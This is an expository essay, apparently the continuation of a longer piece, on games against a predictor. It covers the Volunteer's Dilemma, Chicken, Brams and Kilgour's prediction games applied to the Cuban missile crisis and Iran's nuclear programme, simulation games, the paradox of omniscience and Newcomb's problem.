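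The tie does matter for mutual cooperation. When both drivers in Chicken swerve, neither could have done better without the other doing worse. But if both players in the number game write 1, either could have gained a dollar by writing 2, and the other would have lost nothing. Mutual "cooperation" in this game is therefore a poor model of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The number game is a Volunteer's Dilemma. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, describes a group that gets a shared benefit if at least one member bears the cost of providing it. Everyone would prefer someone else to do it, but if nobody does, they all lose. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, this game has no dominant choice. In Diekmann (1993), *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, a volunteer gets the benefit minus the cost, whatever the others do, while a player who doesn't volunteer gets the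 whole benefit if someone else volunteers and nothing otherwise. With two players, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, volunteering always yields 1, and not volunteering yields 2 or 0. These are exactly the number game's payoffs, with writing 1 as volunteering.

"Volunteer's Dilemma" is a better search term than "Chicken" for earlier work on the number game, because Diekmann ran an experiment with the same payoff table multiplied by 50. Students at the University of Mannheim could volunteer and take 50 points for certain, or not volunteer and get 100 points if the other player volunteered and nothing otherwise. Each point was worth a tenth of a Deutschmark. Of the students who faced this version, 39% chose not to volunteer.

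Besides the two equilibria with unequal payoffs, the game has one in which both players randomise, each defecting just often enough to make the other indifferent between defecting and volunteering. If the other player defects with probability q, defecting is worth 100(1 − q) on average and volunteering is worth 50, so q must be 50%. The students volunteered somewhat more often than the 50% this equilibrium predicts.

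In another version, one player lost 10 points by volunteering and the other lost 50. By the same reasoning, each player's rate of defection depends on the other's loss, so the player who would lose 10 points should defect 50% of the time and the player who would lose 50 should defect only 10% of the time. In fact, the first defected 5% of the time and the second 81%. Students apparently expected the player who would lose less by volunteering to do so, and most of them acted accordingly. Both players have the same order of payoffs as in the number game, T > R = S > P, so the order alone would not have shown which player was likely to volunteer.

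The match is exact only for the two-by-two version. The original game, with numbers from 0 to 10, allows many ways of dividing the money. Economists would recognise it as a Nash demand game, in which two people claim shares of a sum and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the sum.

OrphanWilde's comparison with the Ultimatum Game is about B's ability to foresee A's number rather than the payoff table. This foresight makes A's choice work like a proposal. If A writes 2, A is in effect offering B the remaining dollar, which B can accept by writing 1 or reject by writing 2. In either game, a responder who cares only about money accepts. The comparison explains why A gets the larger share, but it would not hold if B had to choose without knowing A's number.

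The comparison with the Ultimatum Game fails if A writes 1. In the Ultimatum Game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, however generous the offer. In the number game, A gets a dollar for writing 1 whatever B does, so B can punish A only for being greedier than that.

gjm also pointed out that the predictor's role matters. Suppose the predictor is the one making the offer, with $10 to divide, and the responder is committed to refusing anything below $9. The predictor foresees this, offers $9 and keeps $1. An ordinary proposer would probably offer less and end up with nothing, so once the commitment exists, foresight is worth a dollar. But the responder would have had little reason to make the commitment against someone who couldn't foresee it.

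### A predictor who wants to punish

The forum's discussion of God as a player raised the possibility that a predictor values punishing defectors. In the number game, B earns a dollar by giving way to a defector and nothing by holding out. Suppose that being exploited bothers B as much as losing $1.50 would. B's payoff for cooperating against a defector then falls from 1 to −0.5, so B's T, R, P and S are 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, which is the order of the Prisoner's Dilemma. B now defects whatever A does, so it no longer needs to predict A's choice.

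A's payoffs have not changed, so A's best reply to a defector is still to cooperate. If A knows how B feels, A writes 1 and B writes 2, and the predictor gets the larger share. The dollar amounts and rules are the same as before, but the result is different because B's payoff depends on more than dollars.

The resentment has to be strong enough that B would rather get nothing than give way. If being exploited felt like losing 50 cents, B's payoff for giving way would be 0.5, which is still better than nothing, and A could safely write 2. How one describes the motive also matters. If B doesn't mind being exploited but enjoys punishing a defector as much as earning $1.50, then P is 1.5 and S is still 1. B still defects in every case but now prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so B's payoffs are no longer those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

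Because the order of the payoffs decides which game is being played, the payoffs must include everything a player cares about before anyone names the game. An analyst who fills in the table with money, then adds spite or honour to explain a surprising choice, has changed the game but kept the old name. But with enough freedom to add motives afterwards, an analyst can make any choice look like a best reply, so changes to the payoffs need independent evidence.

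### The Cuban missile crisis

Brams and Kilgour try to supply such evidence for a real conflict. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. American officials narrowed their options to a naval blockade and an air strike on the missiles. The Soviet Union could withdraw the missiles or maintain them. Several analysts have treated the crisis as Chicken, with the following ranks (the Soviet Union's come first in each cell):

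| | United States: blockade | United States: air strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union: withdraw** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Soviet Union: maintain** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here withdrawal and blockade are the cooperative choices, and together they produce a compromise. An American air strike counts as an American victory if the Soviets have agreed to withdraw their missiles, but it means nuclear war if they insist on keeping them. Each side would rather back down than go to war. If each had preferred war to backing down alone, its two lowest-ranked outcomes would have switched places, and the crisis would have been a Prisoner's Dilemma.

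Brams and Kilgour think this table misrepresents what the Americans wanted. They leave the Soviet ranks alone and change three of the four American ones:

| | United States: blockade | United States: air strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union: withdraw** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Soviet Union: maintain** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |

In the second table, bombing missiles that the Soviets were already removing is a "dishonorable" act and the Americans' second-worst outcome, while bombing missiles that the Soviets refused to remove is "honorable" and the Americans' best. In the first table, the United States does best by doing the opposite of the Soviet Union, striking if the Soviets withdraw and holding back if they don't. The second table reverses these best replies.

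The new game has no equilibrium in which both sides make a definite choice. If the outcome is the compromise, the Soviet Union would rather keep its missiles. If it keeps them, the United States would rather strike. If the United States strikes, the Soviet Union would rather have withdrawn, and if it withdraws, the United States would rather have stuck to the blockade, which leads back to the compromise. Nine of the 78 games have a cycle like this.

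The evidence for the new ranks is mostly statements by the people involved, and its quality is uneven. President Kennedy offered to lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion if the missiles were removed. Brams and Kilgour take this to show that he preferred compromise to an air strike on departing missiles. But a player of Chicken might make the same offer because holding out for victory was too dangerous. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, wrote, "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them." This threat fits the second table, but a player of Chicken would also want the other side to believe it. His remark that an immediate attack would be "a Pearl Harbor in reverse" is better evidence, because it gives a reason unrelated to bargaining for disliking an air strike.

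The hardest rank to accept is the 4 for bombing missiles that the Soviets refused to remove, which puts bombing above a peaceful withdrawal. At the height of the crisis, President Kennedy estimated the chance of war as between one in three and one in two. The Soviet Union also had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba and, according to later disclosures, would have used them against an invasion. In the first table the air strike leads to nuclear war, while in the second it only thwarts the Soviets, so the tables differ in the outcome they assume as well as in how the Americans felt about the strike.

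The argument does not depend on that rank, however. Suppose the Americans liked the compromise best and an air strike on maintained missiles second best. Their ranks would be 4 and 2 in the top row, and 1 and 3 in the bottom row. Every best reply would match Brams and Kilgour's table, so there would still be no equilibrium. Brams and Kilgour's case requires that the United States preferred the blockade if the Soviets were withdrawing and the air strike if they were not. Given those two preferences, the crisis was not Chicken, and Brams and Kilgour go on to argue that a sufficiently accurate American forecast could make the compromise hold.

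## Working out the result when the predictor plays its best reply

In the table that Brams and Kilgour propose for the missile crisis, the compromise of blockade and withdrawal is not an equilibrium, because the Soviet Union would rather keep its missiles if it is sure of facing only a blockade. But if the United States can predict the Soviet choice well, the Soviets withdraw. The United States would respond to withdrawal with the blockade, which gives the Soviets their second-best outcome, and would attack if they kept the missiles, which gives them their worst.

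The same procedure works for any table in which the predictor plays its best reply to the choice it forecasts. For each of the predictee's choices, the predictor's best reply determines one cell. The predictee compares its own payoffs in those cells and makes the choice that leads to the higher one. If the forecast is always right, the other cells don't matter.

In the version of the crisis that is Chicken, the same procedure leads the Soviets to keep the missiles. If they withdraw, the Americans strike anyway, and the Soviets get a 2. If they keep the missiles, the Americans settle for the blockade, and the Soviets get a 4. Perfect American foresight would therefore produce a Soviet victory if the Americans had these preferences and a compromise if they had the other set.

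### Results for the standard games

Applied to Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma and the three games made from it by changing its payoffs, the procedure gives these results (the numbers are the predictee's payoffs):

| Game | If the predictee cooperates | If the predictee defects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | predictor defects: 0 | predictor defects: 1 | both defect |
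| Chicken | predictor defects: 0 | predictor cooperates: 3 | only the predictee defects |
| Stag Hunt | predictor cooperates: 2 | predictor defects: 1 | both cooperate |
| Concord | predictor cooperates: 2 | predictor cooperates: 1.5 | both cooperate |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the predictor defects whatever it foresees, so its skill at predicting doesn't affect the outcome. Brams and Kilgour leave this game out of their analysis because a player with a dominant choice has no use for a forecast. The predictee would have a reason to cooperate only if the predictor matched the choice it foresaw, which is not its best reply here.

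In the Stag Hunt, prediction helps both players. A hunter whose partner will foresee his choice and match it no longer risks hunting stag alone. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and then play a best reply. They find that if simulating instead adds to the simulator's payoff, so that the simulator always does it, the worse equilibrium of the Stag Hunt disappears.

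Prediction hurts the player being predicted in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. One wins a dollar from the other if the sides match, and loses a dollar if they don't. If the player who wants a match can predict the other's choice, the other player loses every time. Kovařík and colleagues describe a version in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to N. With N = 10 and no prediction, the player who wants to avoid a match can win nine times in ten, for an average gain of 80 cents. Against a perfect predictor, that player loses a dollar every time. They prove that in any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the ability to simulate never makes the simulator worse off, or the simulated player better off, than in the original equilibrium.

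They assume that the predictor foresees even the result of a coin toss. In matching pennies, a player who can toss a coin that the predictor can't foresee breaks even again. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies such players.

### The full number game

In the number game with a limit of $10, the human is the predictee. If the human writes a number n from 0 to 9, the agent's best reply is 10 − n, and the human receives n. Of these numbers, 9 earns the human the most, and the agent's best reply to it is 1.

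If the human writes 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so all eleven replies are equally good for it. The human then gets $10 only if the agent happens to write 0, so writing 10 is better than a certain $9 only if the chance of a 0 is above 90%. If the agent broke the tie at random, writing 10 would earn the human about 91 cents on average.

Brams and Kilgour have a rule for choosing among several equilibria when the forecast is perfect. For each choice, the predictee should find the equilibrium involving it that the predictor likes best, and value the choice by that equilibrium. The predictee should then pick the choice with the highest value. Under this rule, 9 is better than any smaller number. But 10 is part of two equilibria, one where the agent writes 0 and the human gets $10, and another where the agent writes 10 and the human gets nothing. The agent gets nothing in either,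 so the rule doesn't determine which one to use to value 10.

The two-by-two version doesn't show this tie because it leaves out 0 and 3. When those choices are included and the limit is $3, A writing 3 and B writing 0 is also an equilibrium, since B can't earn anything by switching. The two-by-two version also has no counterpart to the even split of $5 each, because $3 can't be split evenly in whole dollars. This makes the conflict look sharper than it is in the original game.

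### Being predicted and moving first

In all these games, a perfectly predicted player gets the same result as one who moves first in full view of the other. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the simulator gets a bonus for simulating, every equilibrium of their game is an equilibrium of the Stackelberg game in which the simulated player leads and cannot randomise. If simulating brings neither a bonus nor a penalty, other equilibria can survive, because the simulator loses nothing by sometimes not simulating.

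A predictor won't always simulate the other player when doing so costs money. In one example, Alice can entrust $100,000 in savings to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without prediction, Bobble would usually have the system defect, so Alice keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system first and always does, Bobble will always have it cooperate, and she will be wasting the $7,000. In one equilibrium, she simulates the system five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while Bobble has it defect 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. In another equilibrium, Bobble usually has the system defect, and Alice keeps her money in the bank without simulating.

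Leading isn't always so harmless for the follower. Kovařík and colleagues give a "commitment game" with these payoffs, the simulated player's first:

| | Simulator: up | Simulator: down |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated player: left** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulated player: right** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is dominant for the simulated player. Without simulation, the simulator expects left and plays down, so it gets 2 and the simulated player gets 1. With reliable simulation, the simulated player still gets 1 from playing left but gets 2 from playing right. It therefore switches to right, so the ability to predict lowers the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1.

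### How accurate the predictor must be

In Chicken, the predictee needs to consider the risk of a wrong forecast. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for either choice. A predictee who defects gets T if the forecast is right, because the predictor gives way, and P if it is wrong. A predictee who cooperates gets S if the forecast is right and R if it is wrong. Defecting is better on average if

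pT + (1 − p)P > pS + (1 − p)R,

which is the same as

p > (R − P) / ((R − P) + (T − S)).

A player who defects loses R − P when the forecast is wrong and gains T − S when it is right. This threshold is a special case of one that Brams and Kilgour derive for two-by-two games in general.

In the two-by-two number game, both differences are 1, so the threshold is 0.5. If a crash is much worse than giving way, the predictor has to be more accurate for defecting to be the better choice. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = −10, the threshold is 13/15, or about 0.87. At 80% accuracy, defecting is worth 1.2 and cooperating 2.2. At 90%, defecting is worth 2.6 and cooperating 2.1.

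In the full number game, the agent's accuracy also affects how much the human should demand. Suppose the agent forecasts a number from 1 to 9, and its wrong forecasts are spread evenly over the other eight numbers. An error hurts the human only if the forecast is too low, because the agent then claims too much. If the agent is guessing at random, the human should write 5. The best number is 6 at 30% accuracy, 7 at 40%, and 9 above 50%.

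These calculations assume that the predictor always acts on its forecast. A predictor that takes its own errors into account might not. Suppose it is 90% accurate in the game with the bad crash, and it knows that the predictee has done the calculation above and will therefore defect. A forecast of cooperation must then be a mistake, so the predictor should ignore it and give way.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, made a general argument of this kind about moving first. If the follower sees the leader's move with even slight noise, the leader's advantage disappears. A follower who already expects a certain move will attribute any surprising observation to noise and stick to the planned reply. The leader can't influence that reply, so can do no better than in a game where both move at once. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026)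 restates the result for equilibria in which no player randomises, in games with finitely many moves and signals where the same signals are possible after every move.

A defecting predictee can still win at Chicken under these conditions, because defection against a cooperator is an equilibrium even when both players move at once. But noise also brings back the opposite equilibrium. A predictor that firmly expects cooperation will dismiss a forecast of defection as an error and defect, so the predictee does best to cooperate. The missile-crisis compromise is harder to sustain because it is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If Washington is certain that Moscow will withdraw its missiles, it will ignore a forecast that Moscow will keep them, so Moscow should keep them.

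The leader can keep much of its advantage when the players randomise. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with some randomising that comes close to the leader's result when the noise is small. The missile crisis has a similar equilibrium. If we treat the ranks in Brams and Kilgour's table as payoffs and assume that American forecasts are 90% accurate, the Soviets withdraw about 96% of the time in this equilibrium. The Americans always choose the blockade when they forecast withdrawal, and they attack about 38% of the time when they forecast that the missiles will stay.

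People may not reason as Bagwell's followers do, either. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's that differed in the quality of the signal. The behaviour of experienced players did not support his result. That makes it more reasonable to assume, as Brams and Kilgour do, that predictors act on good but imperfect forecasts.

### The paradox of omniscience

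A perfect predictor who plays Chicken gets the worse of the two unequal outcomes because the opponent knows about its ability. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), Brams looked for all the two-by-two games in which this happens. Brams counts a game if neither player has a dominant choice and the predictor's omniscience leads to an outcome that is best for the predictee but not for the predictor. Six of the 78 games without ties qualify, including Chicken.

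The definition implies that all six games have two equilibria. In the first, the predictee gets their best outcome, so they have no reason to switch, and the predictor is already playing its best reply. If both players switch, they reach the second equilibrium, because neither has a dominant choice and so each player's best reply changes when the other's choice does. This second equilibrium is the predictor's best outcome, so the players disagree about which equilibrium they want. The predictee gets the one they prefer because the predictor foresees their choice and replies to it.

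The number six can be checked by hand. Label the choices so that each player's best outcome is to defect alone. Each player then wants to do the opposite of the other, which leaves only three possible orders of payoffs:

- T > R > S > P, the order of Chicken
- T > S > R > P, the order of Battle
- T > S > P > R, the order of Hero with the labels swapped

If both players have the same order, there are three games. If they have different orders, there are three more.

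Brams and Kilgour later describe the paradox more loosely, as a case where the predictor does worse than the predictee in terms of ranks. They still count six games, but this description would admit more. Brams himself mentions two other games in which the predictee can force the predictor into an outcome that the predictor ranks lower than the predictee does. He excludes them because the outcome is only the predictee's second-best. The following ranks, with the predictee's first, fit his description:

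| | Predictor: left | Predictor: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictee: top** | 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Predictee: bottom** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Top is dominant for the predictee, and the only equilibrium is top and right, the predictor's best outcome. But against a perfect predictor, the predictee gets 2 by playing top and 3 by playing bottom. A predictee who follows the procedure therefore plays bottom, and the predictor gets its second-worst outcome. Both players would have preferred top and left, but the predictor would play right if it foresaw top.

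A predictor can also do worse than its opponent without being made worse off by its ability to predict. In the two-by-two number game, B gets $1 with prediction. Without it, B could guarantee $1 by writing 1, and would average $1 in the equilibrium where both players randomise. Compared with that equilibrium, B's ability to predict gives A an extra dollar and leaves B's payoff unchanged.

In Chicken, a perfect predictor can do worse than it would in the randomised equilibrium. The predictor gets S, whereas a player who cooperates when both randomise sometimes meets another cooperator and gets R, which is more. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 for T, R, S and P, each player averages 1 in the randomised equilibrium, but the predictor gets 0. In Battle, S is greater than R, so even the predictor does better than it would in the randomised equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues say that the randomised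 equilibrium in such games, including Chicken, is generally worse for both players than either of the other two equilibria. That is true of Battle, but in Chicken the player who would have to give way prefers the randomised equilibrium.

All of this depends on the predictee knowing about the predictor's ability. If A in the number game doesn't know that B can predict and tosses a coin, B earns $2 half the time and $1 otherwise, and predicting in secret is worth 50 cents to B on average.

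Brams thought new rules could rescue the omniscient player by letting both players make further moves from the first outcome. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a game with further moves is a different game from one where each player chooses once.

### Whether predictability is a commitment

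In the discussion under *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader thought the predictor's disadvantage was no stranger than the familiar fact that having more options can hurt. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that visibly giving up an option is often an advantage, because the other player no longer has to guard against it. On this view, being predictable lets a player make binding commitments. Once B knows that A won't cooperate, B has no reason to defect.

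Another participant objected that the human hadn't made a commitment, only a move. The reply was that working out your best strategy against a perfect predictor is "functionally equivalent" to a commitment, because both narrow down what the other player thinks you might do.

According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017), a leader's commitment must be absolute, and the follower must see it before moving. A perfect forecast meets the second condition. Whether anything has to hold the leader to the choice depends on the game. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to give way already wants to defect, so nothing has to bind that player. In Brams and Kilgour's version of the missile crisis, the Soviets would want to keep their missiles once they were sure of a blockade, so a commitment to withdraw would have to bind them.

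The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants, for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents who knew about the setup of Newcomb's problem before the prediction would bind themselves to take one box. On his view, when they later took one box, they would be carrying out that plan rather than deciding. The human who writes 9 in the number game, by contrast, can decide to do so on the spot. Being predictable has the same effect in that game as a commitment, even if the human has no power to make one.

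One commenter in the forum discussion also remarked that a rock resting on a car's accelerator can beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Others replied that a rock has no preferences and so can't win anything. The first commenter added that people who make themselves stupid to gain this advantage face the same difficulties as with any other commitment. One difficulty is timing. For example, another participant suggested that the agent in the number game should modify itself to always write 9. If the human learned of this in time, they should write 1, but if they had already written 9, both players would get nothing.

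### Where causal and evidential reasoning agree

A's argument for defecting in the two-by-two number game looks like evidential reasoning, because A treats the choice as evidence about a forecast B may already have made.

Causal decision theory can support the same choice. If A is confident of defecting, A should also be confident that B has foreseen this and will write 1. The theory requires A to treat B's choice as fixed. A then gets $2 for writing 2 and $1 for writing 1, so A has no reason to reconsider. The two theories can agree because A's defection and B's cooperation are best replies to each other.

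But causal reasoning can support the opposite result just as well. If A is confident of cooperating, A should expect B to foresee that and write 2. Holding B's choice fixed, A gets $1 for writing 1 and nothing for writing 2, so A again has no reason to reconsider, and this time B wins. The equilibrium a causal reasoner reaches depends on what they expected to do at the start. An evidential reasoner compares the two outcomes directly and prefers the one worth $2.

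With an imperfect predictor, the theories can disagree even about a player who is sure of defecting. Take the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and −10 again, with 90% accuracy. Evidential reasoning favours defecting, by 2.6 to 2.1. A causal reasoner who is sure of defecting thinks that the predictor has a 90% chance of giving way. Holding that chance fixed, cooperating would be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, which is more than 2.6. For defection to survive this check, the accuracy must be above

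(S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)),

which is 12/13, or about 0.92. Between 0.87 and 0.92, evidential reasoning recommends defecting and causal reasoning does not.

Kovařík and colleagues conclude more firmly that, in Chicken, the equilibrium favouring the simulator disappears if the simulator always simulates. In their model, the simulator follows a rule for replying to the simulated player's choice, so changing that choice changes the reply. This model fits Alice and Bobble, because Bobble chooses the system's instructions before Alice simulates the system, and those instructions causally affect what she finds. But if B made its forecast yesterday, a causal reasoner choosing today would not accept that the choice can change B's reply, so both equilibria of Chicken would remain possible.

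## Deciding what the predictor wants: Newcomb's problem as a two-player game

A best-replying predictor compares its own payoffs, so we can't work out what it will do without knowing them. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor follows a rule for filling the opaque box, but the story gives it no reason to do so. The predictor's half of the payoff table is therefore missing, and the type of game depends on which payoffs we put there.

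The chooser's payoffs have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let taking one box count as cooperating and taking both as defecting. The predictor cooperates by putting the million in the opaque box and defects by leaving it empty. The chooser's T, R, P and S are then $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. Defecting gains the chooser $1,000 whatever the predictor does, and R exceeds P. Lewis starts from this likeness in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and argues that the two puzzles are the same.

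### Four possible predictors

The next table gives the predictor's payoffs under four assumptions about its motives. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, except in the last row, where a correct forecast is worth 1.

| What the predictor wants | T | R | P | S | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To pay out as little as possible | 0 | −1,000 | −1 | −1,001 | leave the box empty |
| The same, but it values one-boxing at $2 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1 | −1,001 | leave the box empty |
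| To give away as much as possible | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | fill the box |
| To be right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | fill it only for a one-boxer |

A predictor that only wants to save money leaves the opaque box empty whatever it foresees, so the chooser should take both boxes, which yields $1,000. This isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the predictor prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A generous predictor always fills the opaque box, so the chooser can take both and get $1,001,000.

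The game in the second row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players prefer a full box and one-boxing to an empty box and two-boxing. But this predictor also leaves the box empty every time, because doing so saves it a million whatever the chooser does. One-boxers would therefore never find the money, which contradicts the story.

Newcomb's rule is the predictor's best reply only if the predictor prefers to fill the box for a one-boxer (R > T) and to leave it empty for a two-boxer (P > S). Both inequalities hold in a Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R, so a best-replying predictor would break the rule by leaving the box empty even for a one-boxer.

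### Prediction games

Brams and Kilgour include a similar condition in their definition of a "prediction game". The predictor must have no dominant choice, which rules out the Prisoner's Dilemma. The predictee knows how accurate the predictor is and that the predictor will act on the forecast, but doesn't know what the forecast is.

There are 57 two-by-two games in which no outcome is best for both players. Brams and Kilgour pick out eight where a good forecast can lead to a cooperative outcome that is not an equilibrium. Five of these, including their version of the missile crisis, have no equilibrium in which both players make a definite choice. They call these Class I. In the three Class II games, the predictee has a dominant choice and the predictor doesn't, and the only equilibrium is worse for both players than cooperating. (The paper's abstract and conclusion have the two labels the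 wrong way round.)

The predictee's ranks are the same in all three Class II games: 4, 3, 2 and 1 for T, R, P and S, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Only the predictor's ranks differ:

| Predictor's order | Name of the order | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R > T > P > S | Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| R > P > T > S | Assurance | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| R > P > S > T | Coordination | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

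These are the three orders in which a player with R > P does best by matching the other player's choice. A Class II game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma for one player and a Stag Hunt, or something close to it, for the other. Brams and Kilgour note that these games pose Newcomb's problem. A predictor that mainly wants to be right, and slightly prefers correctly predicting one-boxing to correctly predicting two-boxing, has the Assurance order. If it had the opposite slight preference, it would still follow Newcomb's rule, but the game would not be in Class II, because the predictor would prefer the equilibrium to the cooperative outcome.

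### How accurate a matching predictor must be

A matching predictor makes the same choice as the one it forecasts. If its accuracy is p for either choice, the predictee expects pR + (1 − p)S from cooperating and pP + (1 − p)T from defecting. Cooperating is better if p(R − P) is greater than (1 − p)(T − S), which is the same as

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

Cooperating yields R − P more than defecting when the forecast is right, and T − S less when it is wrong. If the payoffs are the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, these differences are 1 and 3, so the threshold is 3/4, the figure Brams and Kilgour give for all three Class II games. For Newcomb's problem, the threshold is the familiar 0.5005. Whenever the predictee has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, T − S is larger than R − P, so the threshold is above one half.

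The predictor's payoffs don't appear in the formula. They matter only because they determine whether the predictor has a reason to match.

The amount in the smaller box matters more. If it held $500,000, the chooser's payoffs would be 3, 2, 1 and 0 in units of $500,000, exactly as in Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, and the threshold would be 0.75. If it held $900,000, the threshold would be 0.95. One-boxing looks attractive in the usual version partly because $1,000 is so little compared with a million.

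Using a single p also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take both. Suppose nine people in ten take one box, and the predictor fills the box for everyone. It is right 90% of the time, but anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. Let a be its accuracy for one-boxers and b its accuracy for two-boxers. One-boxers expect $1,000,000 × a, and two-boxers expect $1,000,000 × (1 − b) + $1,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if a + b is more than 1.001. For the predictor that always fills the box, a is 1 and b is 0, so the sum is 1 and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, despite the predictor's 90% overall accuracy.

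All of these calculations use the evidential rule, so they would not persuade a causal reasoner who thinks the forecast is already settled. Brams and Kilgour explicitly assume that the predictee follows expected payoff rather than dominance when the two conflict.

### Iran and Israel

Brams and Kilgour's example of a Class II game is the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, with Iran as predictee and Israel as predictor. Iran's rank comes first in each cell:

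| | Israel: don't attack | Israel: attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Iran: don't develop weapons** | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **Iran: develop weapons** | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Developing weapons is Iran's dominant strategy, and Israel wants to attack only if Iran is developing them. The only equilibrium is therefore for Iran to develop weapons and Israel to attack, although both countries would prefer that Iran not develop them and Israel not attack. In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with six major powers and the European Union that provided for fifteen years of inspections. Brams and Kilgour suggest that Israel had good intelligence about Iran's programme and that Iran knew this. If we treat the ranks as payoffs and suppose that Israel's forecasts were 90% accurate, Iran's expected payoff was 2.8 from restraint and 2.2 from development.

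The example is weak evidence that a country will give up a dominant choice because its opponent can predict it. Intelligence agencies and inspectors detect enrichment that is already under way, and Israel had threatened to strike before the facilities became too well protected to destroy. If Israel could see what Iran was doing and still respond in time, Iran was in effect moving first. A causal reasoner in Iran's position would then have held back too, because development would have caused the attack.

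Brams and Kilgour acknowledge another explanation, that tighter sanctions could have made restraint Iran's best outcome. Iran would then have had no dominant choice to give up. They think this had probably not happened by 2015, but they give no independent evidence of Iran's preferences. The Israeli government vehemently opposed the agreement, although the table ranks mutual restraint as Israel's best outcome. Israel may have doubted that the agreement would bring about restraint.

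### Who has the dominant choice

The Prisoner's Dilemma, Newcomb's problem and Chicken differ in how many of the players have a dominant choice. Here the predictor in Newcomb's problem has one of the three Class II orders, and all the predictors are perfect and play their best replies:

| Game | Predictee has a dominant choice? | Predictor has a dominant choice? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | yes | both defect |
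| Newcomb's problem | yes | no | both cooperate if the predictee reasons evidentially; both defect if causally |
| Chicken | no | no | the predictee can defect and make the predictor give way |

Someone who calls all three "a Prisoner's Dilemma with a predictor" will expect the wrong result in at least two of them.

It also matters which player predicts. If Iran could foresee Israel's choice but Israel couldn't foresee Iran's, Iran would develop weapons whatever it foresaw, and Israel, knowing this, would attack. Brams and Kilgour note that their Class II games stop being prediction games when the players swap roles.

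In an earlier paper, *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Brams (1975) called the dilemma a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. He assumed that both players' choices were predictable, with one player leading and the other following, and argued that this offered a way out of the dilemma. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma the follower does better by defecting against a cooperator, so something other than the follower's payoffs must make the follower match the leader's cooperation. The predictor's rule does this in Newcomb's problem, but the usual story of the prisoners has nothing equivalent.

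### Ferejohn's table

Another approach is to leave the predictor's wants aside and change the columns of the chooser's table. Brams credits John Ferejohn with a solution to Newcomb's problem that makes dominance and expected payoff consistent. Ferejohn's columns are not what the predictor forecast but whether it was right:

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
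| **Take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now no row is better in both columns, so neither choice dominates. The chooser has to estimate the probability that the forecast is right, and the threshold is again 0.5005.

However, the table only works if the chooser can switch rows without switching columns. Suppose the predictor filled the box after forecasting that the chooser would take only one. The forecast is right if the chooser takes one box and wrong if the chooser takes both, so switching rows also switches columns. To stay in the "right" column, the chooser would have to change what is in the box. A causal reasoner will reject these columns for the same reason that the supporters in the voting example should reject "enough of us vote" as a column.

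Relabelling the columns in the same way removes the dominant choice from every Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Tanya's columns are "Cinque does the same as me" and "Cinque does the opposite". With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, staying silent gives her 2 in the first column and 0 in the second, while confessing gives her 1 and 3. Neither choice is dominant any more, even though the prosecutor's offer and what Tanya knows about Cinque haven't changed. Ferejohn's table suits someone who already accepts the evidential rule and thinks the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, but it gives a committed two-boxer no reason to switch.

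### Whether the two camps are solving different games

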